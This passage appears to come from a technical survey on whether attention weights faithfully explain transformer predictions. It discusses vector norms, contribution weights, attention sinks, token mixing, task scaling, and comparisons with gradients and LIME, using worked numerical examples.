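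They also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck sequences of any length with completely uniform attention in every layer. The information needed for the prediction then has to come from the value vectors. A matched pair such as "(" and ")" no longer affects which bracket can come next, so the model can give the two brackets vectors that cancel in the sum. The remaining sum depends on the brackets that are still open, and the feed-forward network can compute the prediction from it. An attention highlight of this model would colour every bracket the same, even though the prediction depends on a particular one.

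These results avoid Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection because every model computed its own attention with trained parameters. But they come from a small artificial language, not from text classification. The variation also depends on the design. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell from over 2 to 0.24.

### Changing attention in language models

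*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, credits the 2019 experiments with helping move research from looking at attention weights to changing them. Serrano and Smith's erasure method has since become a way to produce explanations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each step of a language model's written reasoning affects what the model writes next. The method sets the attention weights on one step to zero in every head of a layer and rescales the remaining weights. This is only an approximation, because later steps already contain information from the removed step.

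If changing the attention weights changes the output, the weights have some effect, but not necessarily the one a highlight suggests. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a stricter test to attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. It compares how the model's next-word predictions change when a different noun really is the subject with how they change after an intervention on the attention. If the heads do what their attention pattern suggests, the two changes should be similar across the whole vocabulary.

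Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of removing it. Language models give less attention to words further back, and one hypothesis is that articles, prepositions and punctuation help to carry information across the gap. Dangal and Shakya added up to 2 to the similarity scores of these tokens in every head and layer. They measured a 16 to 24 per cent rise in attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens.

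The extra attention brought little or no benefit. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement in using earlier context. The larger LLaMA model did up to 5 percentage points worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. Their intervention supports the narrower conclusion that more attention to these particular tokens doesn't help. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the rise may have been smaller at the distances where they found no benefit. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was text classification.

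A second experiment in the paper supports Dangal and Shakya's view less strongly than they claim. The models had to recall a name from earlier in the text, with similar names as distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 per cent of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5 per cent. LLaMA-1B's attention had also fallen further, by 90 per cent compared with 82 per cent for OPT-1.3B, so the model that lost more attention did worse. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless say the result is the opposite of what the loss of attention over distance would predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models recalled names more accurately at longer distances, where attention was lower, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

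A token's usefulness seems to depend more on the information in its vector than on how much attention it receives. Adding a positive constant to a token's similarity score increases its value vector's share of the mixture but can't add information the vector lacks.

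## Why can a heavily attended token contribute little to the prediction?

Suppose a classifier reads the review "awful plot", and the [CLS] query of one head puts a weight of 0.80 on the separator, 0.15 on "awful" and 0.05 on "plot". (For simplicity, we ignore the weight of [CLS] on itself.) A highlight of these weights would make the separator by far the darkest token. But the head may still pass on mostly information from "awful", because attention multiplies each token's vector by its weight, and the separator's vector may be very short.

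Some tokens, such as separators, also receive large weights in almost every text, regardless of content. In deeper layers, the vector at the position of "plot" may contain a lot of information from "awful", so a large weight there may reflect "awful" even though the highlight colours "plot".

### Weight times length

BERT multiplies each head's output by that head's part of a learned output matrix before it adds the heads together. We can apply this matrix to each value vector first and take the weighted sum afterwards, because the result is the same. If ṽ_t is the value vector of token t after this multiplication, the head's output is

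$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t \tilde{v}_t .$$

Each token therefore adds the vector α_t ṽ_t to the output, and the attention weight α_t is only one of its two factors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length (norm) of the whole vector, α_t‖ṽ_t‖. If ṽ_t is (0.05, 0) for the separator, (2, 0) for "awful" and (0, 1) for "plot", the weighted lengths are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.05. The separator has more than five times the attention weight of "awful" but adds the shortest vector.

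A token's contribution across several heads can be measured by adding its vectors from all the heads and taking the length of the sum. If two heads add opposite vectors for the same token, the vectors cancel out, which averaging the heads' attention weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the length ‖ṽ_t‖ varies when pre-trained BERT processes 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation was 22 per cent of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could add a vector about 13 times as long as another token with the same attention weight.

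For certain tokens, length also tended to fall as weight rose, offsetting it. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. Large weights are therefore most likely to exaggerate a token's contribution when they fall on markers and punctuation.

Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. Excluding markers, full stops and commas, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.69, compared with 0.28 between rarity and attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through their shorter vectors, and a highlight based only on attention weights misses most of this effect.

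Translation can be used to test these measures because people can mark which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest vector. In the best layer, using the vectors lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. Averaged over all layers, it fell from 68.5 to 60.4 per cent. Vector length is therefore a better guide than attention weight to which words correspond, but the test did not measure which words determine a label.

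They left fine-tuned versions of BERT, which include most classifiers, for future work. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, [CLS] and the separator get a lot of attention after fine-tuning, but the amount depends on the task. The survey also says that most of the important heads remain hard to interpret even when researchers take vector lengths into account.

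### Adding direction

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, so length alone can still overstate what a token contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of each token's vector lies along the direction of the output:

$$c_t = \frac{o \cdot \alpha_t \tilde{v}_t}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \alpha_t \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_t \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, \tilde{v}_t).$$

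The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The contribution weights always sum to 1, because the vectors α_t ṽ_t add up to o, and o · o = ‖o‖².

In the example, the output is (0.34, 0.05), with a squared length of 0.1181. "Awful" gets 0.34 × 0.30 / 0.1181 = 0.86. The table compares the measures.

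| | Separator | awful | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Vector added to the output | (0.04, 0) | (0.30, 0) | (0, 0.05) |
| Length of that vector | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Contribution weight | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

"Plot" adds a slightly longer vector than the separator but gets a much smaller contribution weight, because its vector is almost at right angles to the output.

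When a layer has several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each token's vector with the combined output of the whole layer. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little to the layer gets a small total, even though its attention weights sum to 1, as they do in every head.

They also examined which of the three factors matters most in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that processes text from left to right. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in contribution weights, its product with the relative length for 58 per cent, and its product with the cosine for 83 per cent. Direction therefore seems to matter more than length. But the regression can't show whether contribution weights are faithful to the model's predictions, because these weights are by definition the product of the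 three factors.

### Testing contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the effect of removing tokens' contributions in four language models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They used school maths problems (GSM8K) and educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), with up to 512 tokens per text. In every layer and head, they scored each token by its average contribution to later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

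The token-removal tests compared four scores: attention weights, weights times length, weights times length relative to the output, and the absolute value of the contribution weights. On the maths problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Removing the tokens they ranked highest harmed performance most, and removing those they ranked lowest harmed it least. Attention weights did worst, and adding direction improved the results more than adding length. The order of the four scores was largely the same on the web pages.

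The results come from language models, not from classifiers fine-tuned to assign labels. The task closest to text classification is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On BoolQ, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its accuracy longest when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove. The measure can be computed for BERT, but we can't infer from this how much it would improve a highlight of a film review.

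The test also suits contribution weights because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the term α_t ṽ_t that a contribution weight describes. Deleting the word from the text would also change the other words' vectors and the attention weights, so the gap between the measures might then be smaller.

In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove tokens that attract attention in nearly every text, which they identified by a cosine above 0.95 with the marker at the start of the text. When they allowed these tokens to be removed too, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing tokens by contribution weight degraded them gradually.

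They treat the collapse as a sign that attention mistakes structural tokens for important ones. But the test counts a larger drop in performance as a sign of faithfulness, so attention would score better than contribution weights in this version. Contribution weights therefore do better when top-ranked tokens are removed only if the test is restricted to tokens that carry meaning. That restriction is reasonable for a highlight, which is meant to show words.

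The collapse also shows that removing a token with a small contribution weight can change the output substantially. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and vectors of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two weighted vectors cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2) and both tokens have a contribution weight of 0. Yet setting the first token's vector to zero changes the output to (−0.4, 0.2).

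### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that takes a large share of attention in nearly every text. The best-known example in BERT is the separator. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that, across about 1,000 Wikipedia passages, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT went to separators. An even spread would have given them about 1.6 per cent. Attention went more to [CLS] in the early layers, and to full stops and commas in the deepest layers.

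More than 90 per cent of the attention from the separator's own position went to separators. This is evidence against the idea that the separator received so much attention because it stored a summary of the passage for other positions to use. To build that summary, its position should have attended broadly to the text.

Clark and colleagues think attention to the separator is more likely a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. Words that aren't nouns can't be direct objects, and in this head they mostly attend to the separator.

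To test the idea, they measured how sensitive BERT's predictions of masked words were to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for weights on the separator were very small, so small changes in attention to it had little effect on the predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found also support this idea. Brunner and colleagues found further support using effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output. When they applied it to the same kind of passages, the peak at the separator disappeared.

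Sinks also occur in models other than BERT. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies and report that in LLaMA and similar language models the first token often has the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. They call a token a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little meaning, because a word may also receive high attention for its meaning.

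A numerical threshold therefore can't identify sinks reliably. The survey describes a rule that counts a token as a sink if its column of the attention matrix adds up to more than some multiple of the average column total, such as 1,000. No token in BERT could pass that test, because each row sums to 1, so the average column total is 1 and the largest possible total is the number of tokens, which is at most 512.

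Su and colleagues group the main explanations of sinks as follows:

- **Softmax and no-ops.** Softmax forces every row of weights to sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. A token that adds almost nothing to the output is a harmless place for it.
- **Outlier circuits.** Certain parts of the network produce unusually large numbers at particular positions, which then attract attention from everywhere.
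- **Implicit bias.** A sink acts like a constant that the model can add to a head's output, because the vector at that position hardly changes from text to text.

These accounts are compatible because the first explains why a model needs a sink, the second how the sink arises, and the third what it does.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces one such circuit in the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's similarity score by the same amount for all queries. Softmax cancels key biases but not query biases. The first feed-forward network turns the first token's position vector into a vector with a few very large entries, and the resulting key closely matches the query bias in most heads.

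They tested this explanation by changing parts of the model and measuring the share of attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position. The average was 56 per cent in the unchanged model and 25 per cent without the query biases. It dropped to 2 per cent when the first token received the position vector of the second. Erasing the first token's word vector made no noticeable difference.

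In GPT-2, then, the sink forms at the first position, whatever word is there. If a text begins with an ordinary word instead of a special token, that word will look important in a highlight regardless of its meaning, and dropping the special tokens won't help. Ran-Milo and colleagues also note that other models have sinks without having every part of this circuit, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

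### Do sinks do nothing, or suppress information?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute the view that attention to a sink is a no-op and that the sink is therefore dispensable. In the LLaMA-3.1-8B model, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 14 per cent. (The paper lists identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero but computed the attention weights as usual, perplexity rose steadily, so the short vector had some effect on the predictions.

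Their explanation is that the sink's value vector points away from the others. Its average cosine with other tokens' value vectors was about −0.2, while those vectors had cosines of about 0.2 with one another. Many small weights on irrelevant words add up in the direction those words share, and the sink cancels some of that sum.

A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from a no-op. Suppose the other tokens have an average value of 1 and the sink gets a weight of α. If the sink's value is 0, the output is 1 − α, which reaches zero only when the sink gets all the attention. If its value is −0.2, the output is

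$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 1 + \alpha\cdot(-0.2) = 1 - 1.2\,\alpha ,$$

which is zero at α = 0.83. Beyond that point, the output grows again in the opposite direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this pattern in LLaMA, where the shortest outputs occurred at sink weights clearly below 1.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the passive view from models that answer questions about images. In these models, a few patches of an image can receive more than 100 times an even share of the attention without showing the object in question. When the researchers altered the keys of these patches so that they no longer attracted attention, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in four models with strong image sinks.

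The attention maps changed far more than the answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy stayed at 73 per cent, while the share of images in which the most-attended patch lay on the right object rose from zero to 47 per cent. Anyone using the original maps to explain the answers would have pointed to the wrong part of every image.

This experiment contradicts Cunningham and Muça Cirone's less directly than it may seem to, because most of the freed attention went to a text token that was already a sink. The models therefore lost one sink but kept another, whereas Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed what the main sink added to the output. Image sinks may be dispensable copies, while the main sink's contribution is useful.

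Zhang and colleagues also found an exception in the Gemma-4 models, where image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their attention layers. A heavily attended token that seems meaningless can therefore contribute heavily to a layer's output, so it is safer to check its value vector than to assume it contributes nothing.

On either view, a dark highlight on a separator doesn't mean that the separator's content is a reason for the label. But if sinks suppress information, the weight on the separator partly controls how much the other words contribute, and a highlight that leaves out the separator doesn't show this effect.

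### What a sink does to a highlight

Suppose the review is now "The plot is awful." with a full stop. The table shows how a highlight changes when we remove the markers, then the punctuation, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 each time.

| | [CLS] and separator | The | plot | is | awful | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
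| Markers removed | – | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Punctuation removed too | – | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.60 | – |

With all tokens included, the markers and the full stop take 80 per cent of the weight. Removing the markers makes the full stop the darkest part of the sentence. "Awful" stands out only in the last row, although the four words together received just 20 per cent of the total attention.

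Removing punctuation also assumes that the classifier doesn't use it. A sentiment classifier could well learn to rely on exclamation marks, and then the highlight would hide a real reason for the label. Vector lengths or contribution weights handle sinks better, because they reduce a token's score only if the token adds little to the output.

When a highlight combines several heads, it also matters whether the markers are removed before or after averaging. Suppose one head has found something relevant and another is mostly idle:

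| | Separator | awful | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active head | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Idle head | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Averaging the heads and then removing the separator gives 0.72 for "awful" and 0.28 for "plot". If we remove the separator from each head, rescale the weights and then average, "awful" gets 0.475 and "plot" gets 0.525. The idle head had 5 per cent of its attention on the two words, but rescaling gave that 5 per cent as much influence as the active head's 80 per cent. Markers such as the separator should therefore be removed after averaging.

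Sinks may affect some rows less than others. In the last layer of pre-trained BERT, Clark and colleagues found that attention in the [CLS] row was, on average, spread about as broadly as if it were divided evenly among 49 tokens. A highlight made only from that row may therefore suffer less from sinks than one averaged over all layers, though fine-tuning can change the pattern.

### When a position no longer stands for its word

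Even when a token has a large weight and a long vector, much of the information in that vector may come from other words. Suppose that after the first few layers of a transformer, 60 per cent of the information at the position of "plot" comes from "plot" and 40 per cent from "awful", while the information at the position of "awful" comes only from "awful". If the last layer puts a weight of 0.6 on "plot" and 0.2 on "awful", a highlight makes "plot" three times as dark as "awful". Tracing the information back to the words, as attention rollout tries to do, gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44 for "awful" and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "plot".

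Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT with 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases. They first tested whether each token could still be identified from the last-layer vector at its position. They trained a linear map to estimate the token's original vector from the last-layer one, then checked which token in the same text had the original vector closest to that estimate. This identified 93 per cent of the tokens correctly.

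Recognising a word from its vector doesn't mean that most of the vector comes from that word, so that result may not justify treating each position as if it represented only its own word. In a second experiment, they used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median contribution of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
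| Positions where another token contributes more | 0% | 18% | 30% |

By the last layer, nearly 90 per cent of the measured influence on a typical vector came from other tokens. The position's own token was still usually the largest single contributor. It accounted for 10.7 per cent, about six times an even share in a text of average length (58 tokens).

These percentages compare gradient lengths, not exact amounts of information, and a fine-tuned classifier may mix its tokens differently. But they are a reason to doubt the practice of adding up attention to the same position across layers, since that position may represent a different mixture of tokens at each layer.

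In every layer, a token's nearest neighbours contributed most to the mixing. This suggests that the colour of a highlighted word often reflects the phrase around it. If "plot" is dark in "awful plot", a reader may interpret the highlight more accurately by considering the whole phrase than by looking for significance in "plot" alone.

### Tying positions to their words

Another response to mixing is to train the classifier to keep more information about each word at that word's position. A classifier gains nothing from preserving a word that doesn't help predict the label, so the state at that position can hold information from the rest of the text instead. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) compared several ways of discouraging this in the BiLSTM classifiers from the 2019 debate.

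In the method they call tying, training adds a penalty for the distance between each state h_t and the embedding e_t of the word at that position:

$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where T is the number of tokens and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method also trains the model to fill in masked words, as in BERT's general training. Two simpler methods attach the embedding to the state or add it to the state.

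Tutek and Šnajder then replaced the learned attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. On IMDB reviews, with additive attention, the results were as follows:

| Training method | F1 with learned weights | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 |
| Embedding attached | 88.3 | −10.2 | −14.0 |
| Tying | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
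| Masked words | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights, probably because it stopped most states from encoding the label. It also lowered F1 by 1.2 points. In one example from the SST data set, putting all the attention on a neutral word gave a probability close to 50 per cent, so moving attention to such words weakened the prediction.

Attaching the embedding had almost no effect, and Tutek and Šnajder say that adding it to the state worked about equally well. Yet adding it roughly doubled their estimate of the information each state contained about its own word, from 2.5 to 5.0 for the most frequent words on IMDB. Tying raised the estimate only slightly further, to 5.2. As with BERT, a state must contain less of everything else as well as containing its own word. Tying encourages that reduction, but simply adding the embedding does not.

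When predictions are more sensitive to attention, it is harder to find alternative highlights for the same output, but this doesn't prove that the original highlight is right. Tutek and Šnajder say their methods are not foolproof and that they lacked human rationales for most of the data sets. The benefit also tended to shrink in deeper models. With three BiLSTM layers, equal weights lowered the tied IMDB model's F1 by only 7.6 points, compared with 56.2 for one layer, and the masked-word results were erratic. The same penalty would therefore probably not work as well in a twelve-layer transformer.

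### Task scaling

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the states as they were and added a score that depends only on the word. With this method, called task scaling, the classifier's weighted sum becomes

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\, h_t ,$$

where s_t is the score for the word at position t. In the simplest version, each word in the vocabulary has one learned number u_t, and s_t is u_t times the sum of the entries in the word's embedding. The score for "awful" is thus the same in every text, like a coefficient in a bag-of-words model. A second version learns a separate number for every entry of the embedding, and a third passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network.

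Chrysostomou and Aletras tested these versions on five data sets with five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows the average share of the text they had to delete, most important tokens first, before the predicted label changed, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Word ranking | Ordinary model | Simplest task scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
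| BERT | Attention weight | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Weight times its gradient | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | Attention weight | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | Weight times its gradient | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Task scaling helped more when the ranking multiplied each attention weight by its gradient. In tests that deleted only the top-ranked word, ranking by attention weight alone often did worse with task scaling than without it. With additive attention, for example, deleting that word changed the label in 7.3 per cent of cases with the simplest version of task scaling, compared with 8.4 per cent in the ordinary model.

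The difference arises because, with task scaling, each token adds its attention weight α_t times s_t times its readout to the class score. Highlighting the raw attention weight leaves out s_t, the factor that made the explanations better, whereas the weight times its gradient includes all three factors.

Some of the improvement may come from the model rather than its explanations, since a classifier that relies on fewer words changes its label after fewer deletions. Consistent with this, Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that task scaling in most cases improved integrated gradients and two other methods that don't use attention. Their comparison therefore shows that the modified classifiers are easier to explain, but it is weaker evidence that attention itself has become more faithful.

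### What the corrected measures leave out

Vector lengths and contribution weights correct the attention weights within a single attention step, but the prediction also depends on the rest of the network. For example, these measures leave out the residual connection. If [CLS] had a vector of (3, 0) before the head added (0.34, 0.05), about 90 per cent of the resulting first component was already there. The contribution weight of 0.86 for "awful" is therefore its share of a fairly small change.

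The feed-forward network that follows can enlarge or remove parts of that change, and neither measure includes this step. Suppose one of the network's units activates only when the second component exceeds 0.04. The 0.05 from "plot" would activate the unit, even though "plot" has a contribution weight of only 0.02.

In all but the last layer, the output also passes through many further attention steps and feed-forward networks before the model predicts a label. A contribution of 0.1 in layer 3 may not matter as much as the same contribution in layer 11, so averaging contributions over layers raises the same problem as averaging attention weights. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer, the results became less stable and the advantage of contribution weights narrowed.

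The last omission is the classifier's readout, which determines how each component of the final vector affects the label. Suppose the output (0.34, 0.05) from "awful plot" goes straight to the output layer. A sentiment classifier might use only the first component. "Awful" then supplies 0.30 of the class score of 0.34, about 88 per cent, which is close to its contribution weight. A topic classifier that separates film reviews from restaurant reviews might use only the second component. "Awful" would then add nothing, and the entire score of 0.05 would come from "plot", the word with the smallest attention weight.

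## Can a highlight show whether a word counts for or against the predicted class?

Suppose a sentiment classifier with one attention layer reads the review "great but dull". It gives weights of 0.5 to "great", 0.1 to "but" and 0.4 to "dull", and the readouts for the positive class are 1, 0 and −2. (We again leave out the markers.) The class score is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.3 .$$

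The score is below zero, so the classifier labels the review negative. An attention highlight would make "great" the darkest word because it gets the most attention. If we remove "great" and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, "but" gets 0.2, "dull" gets 0.8, and the score falls to −1.6, so "great" made the negative label less likely.

Vector lengths and contribution weights wouldn't solve this problem, because neither refers to a class.

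The network computes all its attention weights before the output layer scores the classes. The attention map from a single forward pass is therefore the same for every class, and so is a rollout map. If a news classifier rates a story as business with politics a close second, the highlight can't show which words favored one over the other.

### What gradients and LIME contain that attention lacks

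Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly what a gradient contains in their one-layer model. With one head, and with r_t for the readout of token t, their formula is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(r_t - f)\, W_k^\top q .$$

Here e_t is the token's embedding, W_v and W_k turn embeddings into values and keys, W_ℓ is the output layer, and q is the [CLS] query. With several heads, the gradient is the average over the heads.

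The two terms correspond to the two ways a small change to the embedding can affect the score. The change alters the token's value vector, which contributes to the output in proportion to α_t. It also alters the token's key, and therefore its attention weight. The second term contains r_t − f because more attention to a token raises the score only if the token's readout is higher than the current score.

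Both terms contain α_t, so attention and gradients should correlate to some extent in this model, as Jain and Wallace required of a faithful explanation. But both terms also depend on the output layer, so the first term can point in a direction that lowers the score even when the attention weight is large.

Taking the length of the gradient discards this information, but gradient times input keeps a sign. The model has no bias terms, so multiplying the formula by e_t gives

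$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t r_t + \alpha_t s_t\,(r_t - f),$$

where s_t is the similarity score before softmax. The first part is the token's exact contribution. The second part can reverse the sign, because it depends on the absolute level of the similarity scores and not only on the differences between them. The table shows two sets of similarity scores that both give the weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

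| | great | but | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution to the positive score | 0.50 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Similarity scores, first case | 1.61 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Gradient times input, first case | 1.55 | 0 | −1.74 |
| Similarity scores, second case | −1.39 | −3 | −1.61 |
| Gradient times input, second case | −0.40 | −0.09 | 0.30 |

In the second case, gradient times input has the wrong sign for both adjectives. Multiplying the gradient by the whole embedding estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. That would also raise the similarity score to zero, so the token would get more attention. The sign of gradient times input can therefore be wrong even in a one-layer model.

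Lopardo and colleagues also derived an approximation for LIME. For one head and a word that occurs once, at position t, the coefficient is

$$\beta \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t r_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, r_{h,t}\right).$$

The factor 3/2 comes from how LIME samples the words to remove. The first product is again the word's exact contribution. The second product is the contribution of the unknown-word marker that replaces removed words. Here α_{h,t} is the weight the marker would get at that position if it replaced every word.

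If the replacement marker contributes nothing, the coefficients are 0.75 for "great", 0 for "but" and −1.20 for "dull". If the marker contributes −0.1 at each position, they become 0.90, 0.15 and −1.05. "But" then seems to support the positive class, only because the marker is slightly negative. Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement carefully. The approximation is for long texts, so this three-word example can only illustrate it.

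Both formulas include the readout, which the attention weight lacks. If a token's readout is zero, LIME's first product is zero no matter how much attention the token received. In one of the paper's examples, all the methods gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative.

The LIME result requires a text that is long but fills only a small part of the model's input window, with no repeated words. The formula still matched LIME's output well on a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the two sets of coefficients was 0.81, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the coefficients were.

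Neither formula covers a deeper model. To check one, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on IMDB and compared LIME with first-layer attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME coefficients. Attention and LIME were fairly similar in which words they marked as important, but the words with the most attention tended to lower the positive score. Because the comparison used only one review, it can't show how common this is.

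### How often does the top word have the opposite effect?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often an explanation gets the direction wrong. They take the word x* with the largest score in absolute terms, remove it, and record the change in the probability of the predicted class ŷ:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}} .$$

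If a word has a positive score, removing it should lower the probability of the predicted class, so ΔC should be positive. An explanation violates the test if the score and ΔC have opposite signs. In "great but dull", a sigmoid output gives the negative label a probability of 57 per cent. Removing "great" raises it to 83 per cent, so ΔC is negative. The attention score for "great" is positive, so the highlight violates the test.

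Liu and colleagues used nine data sets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, topic classification and question answering. The text classifiers had a recurrent or convolutional encoder with one attention layer. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images. To reduce the effect of unusual inputs, the researchers averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the word, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with the mask token.

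The nine explanation methods included one by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which combines attention gradients with relevance scores, and a later version without the relevance scores. The table shows the percentage of violations for most of the methods:

| Word scores | Simpler attention models, mostly on text | Transformers, on questions about images |
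|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues | – | 26.5 |
| The later version | – | 21.2 |

In the simpler models, the word or image region with the most attention had the opposite effect in almost a third of cases. In the transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores, and gradient times input was slightly worse. The transformer tasks involved images, so these results are not evidence about BERT text classifiers. But opposite effects also became more common in text classifiers on Yelp and SST when Liu and colleagues added more non-linear layers, so depth itself seems to make it harder to tell whether a word counts for or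 against the predicted class.

Other faithfulness measures didn't detect the problem. With LXMERT, explanations that failed the test had almost the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores as those that passed. Both scores are computed by removing or keeping many words at once, so the effect of a wrong sign on the top word can be averaged out.

However, the test checks only that top word, so a method can pass without identifying any word that counts against the class. The two methods with the fewest violations on the transformers produce no negative scores. They do well because their top word usually supports the prediction, but they don't show which words oppose it.

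A word's exact contribution and the effect of removing it can have opposite signs. Suppose a positive review contains "decent", "superb" and "moving", with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and readouts of 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5. "Decent" contributes 0.40 to the score of 1.10, more than either other word. But removing it raises the score to 3.5, because attention averages the readouts and mild praise lowers the average. An exact list of contributions would therefore fail the violation test here, although each sign correctly describes the word's part in the sum.

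### Multiplying attention by its gradient

In a classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, the gradient of a chosen class's score with respect to the attention weight α_t is the readout r_t. Multiplying the weight by this gradient therefore gives the word's exact contribution to that score, α_t r_t, including its sign. For the negative class, the words in "great but dull" contribute −0.5, 0 and 0.8, and a highlight could show positive and negative contributions in different colours.

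The violation test supports multiplying attention by its gradient, but it doesn't show that the gradient's sign alone is responsible for the improvement. On Yelp, the violation rate was 31 per cent with raw attention, 16 per cent using only the gradient's sign, 15 per cent using only its size, and 2 per cent using the full gradient. On AG News, the rate fell from 28 per cent to 18 per cent with the sign alone and to 7 per cent with the size alone. The size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class, so much of the improvement must come from choosing a better top word.

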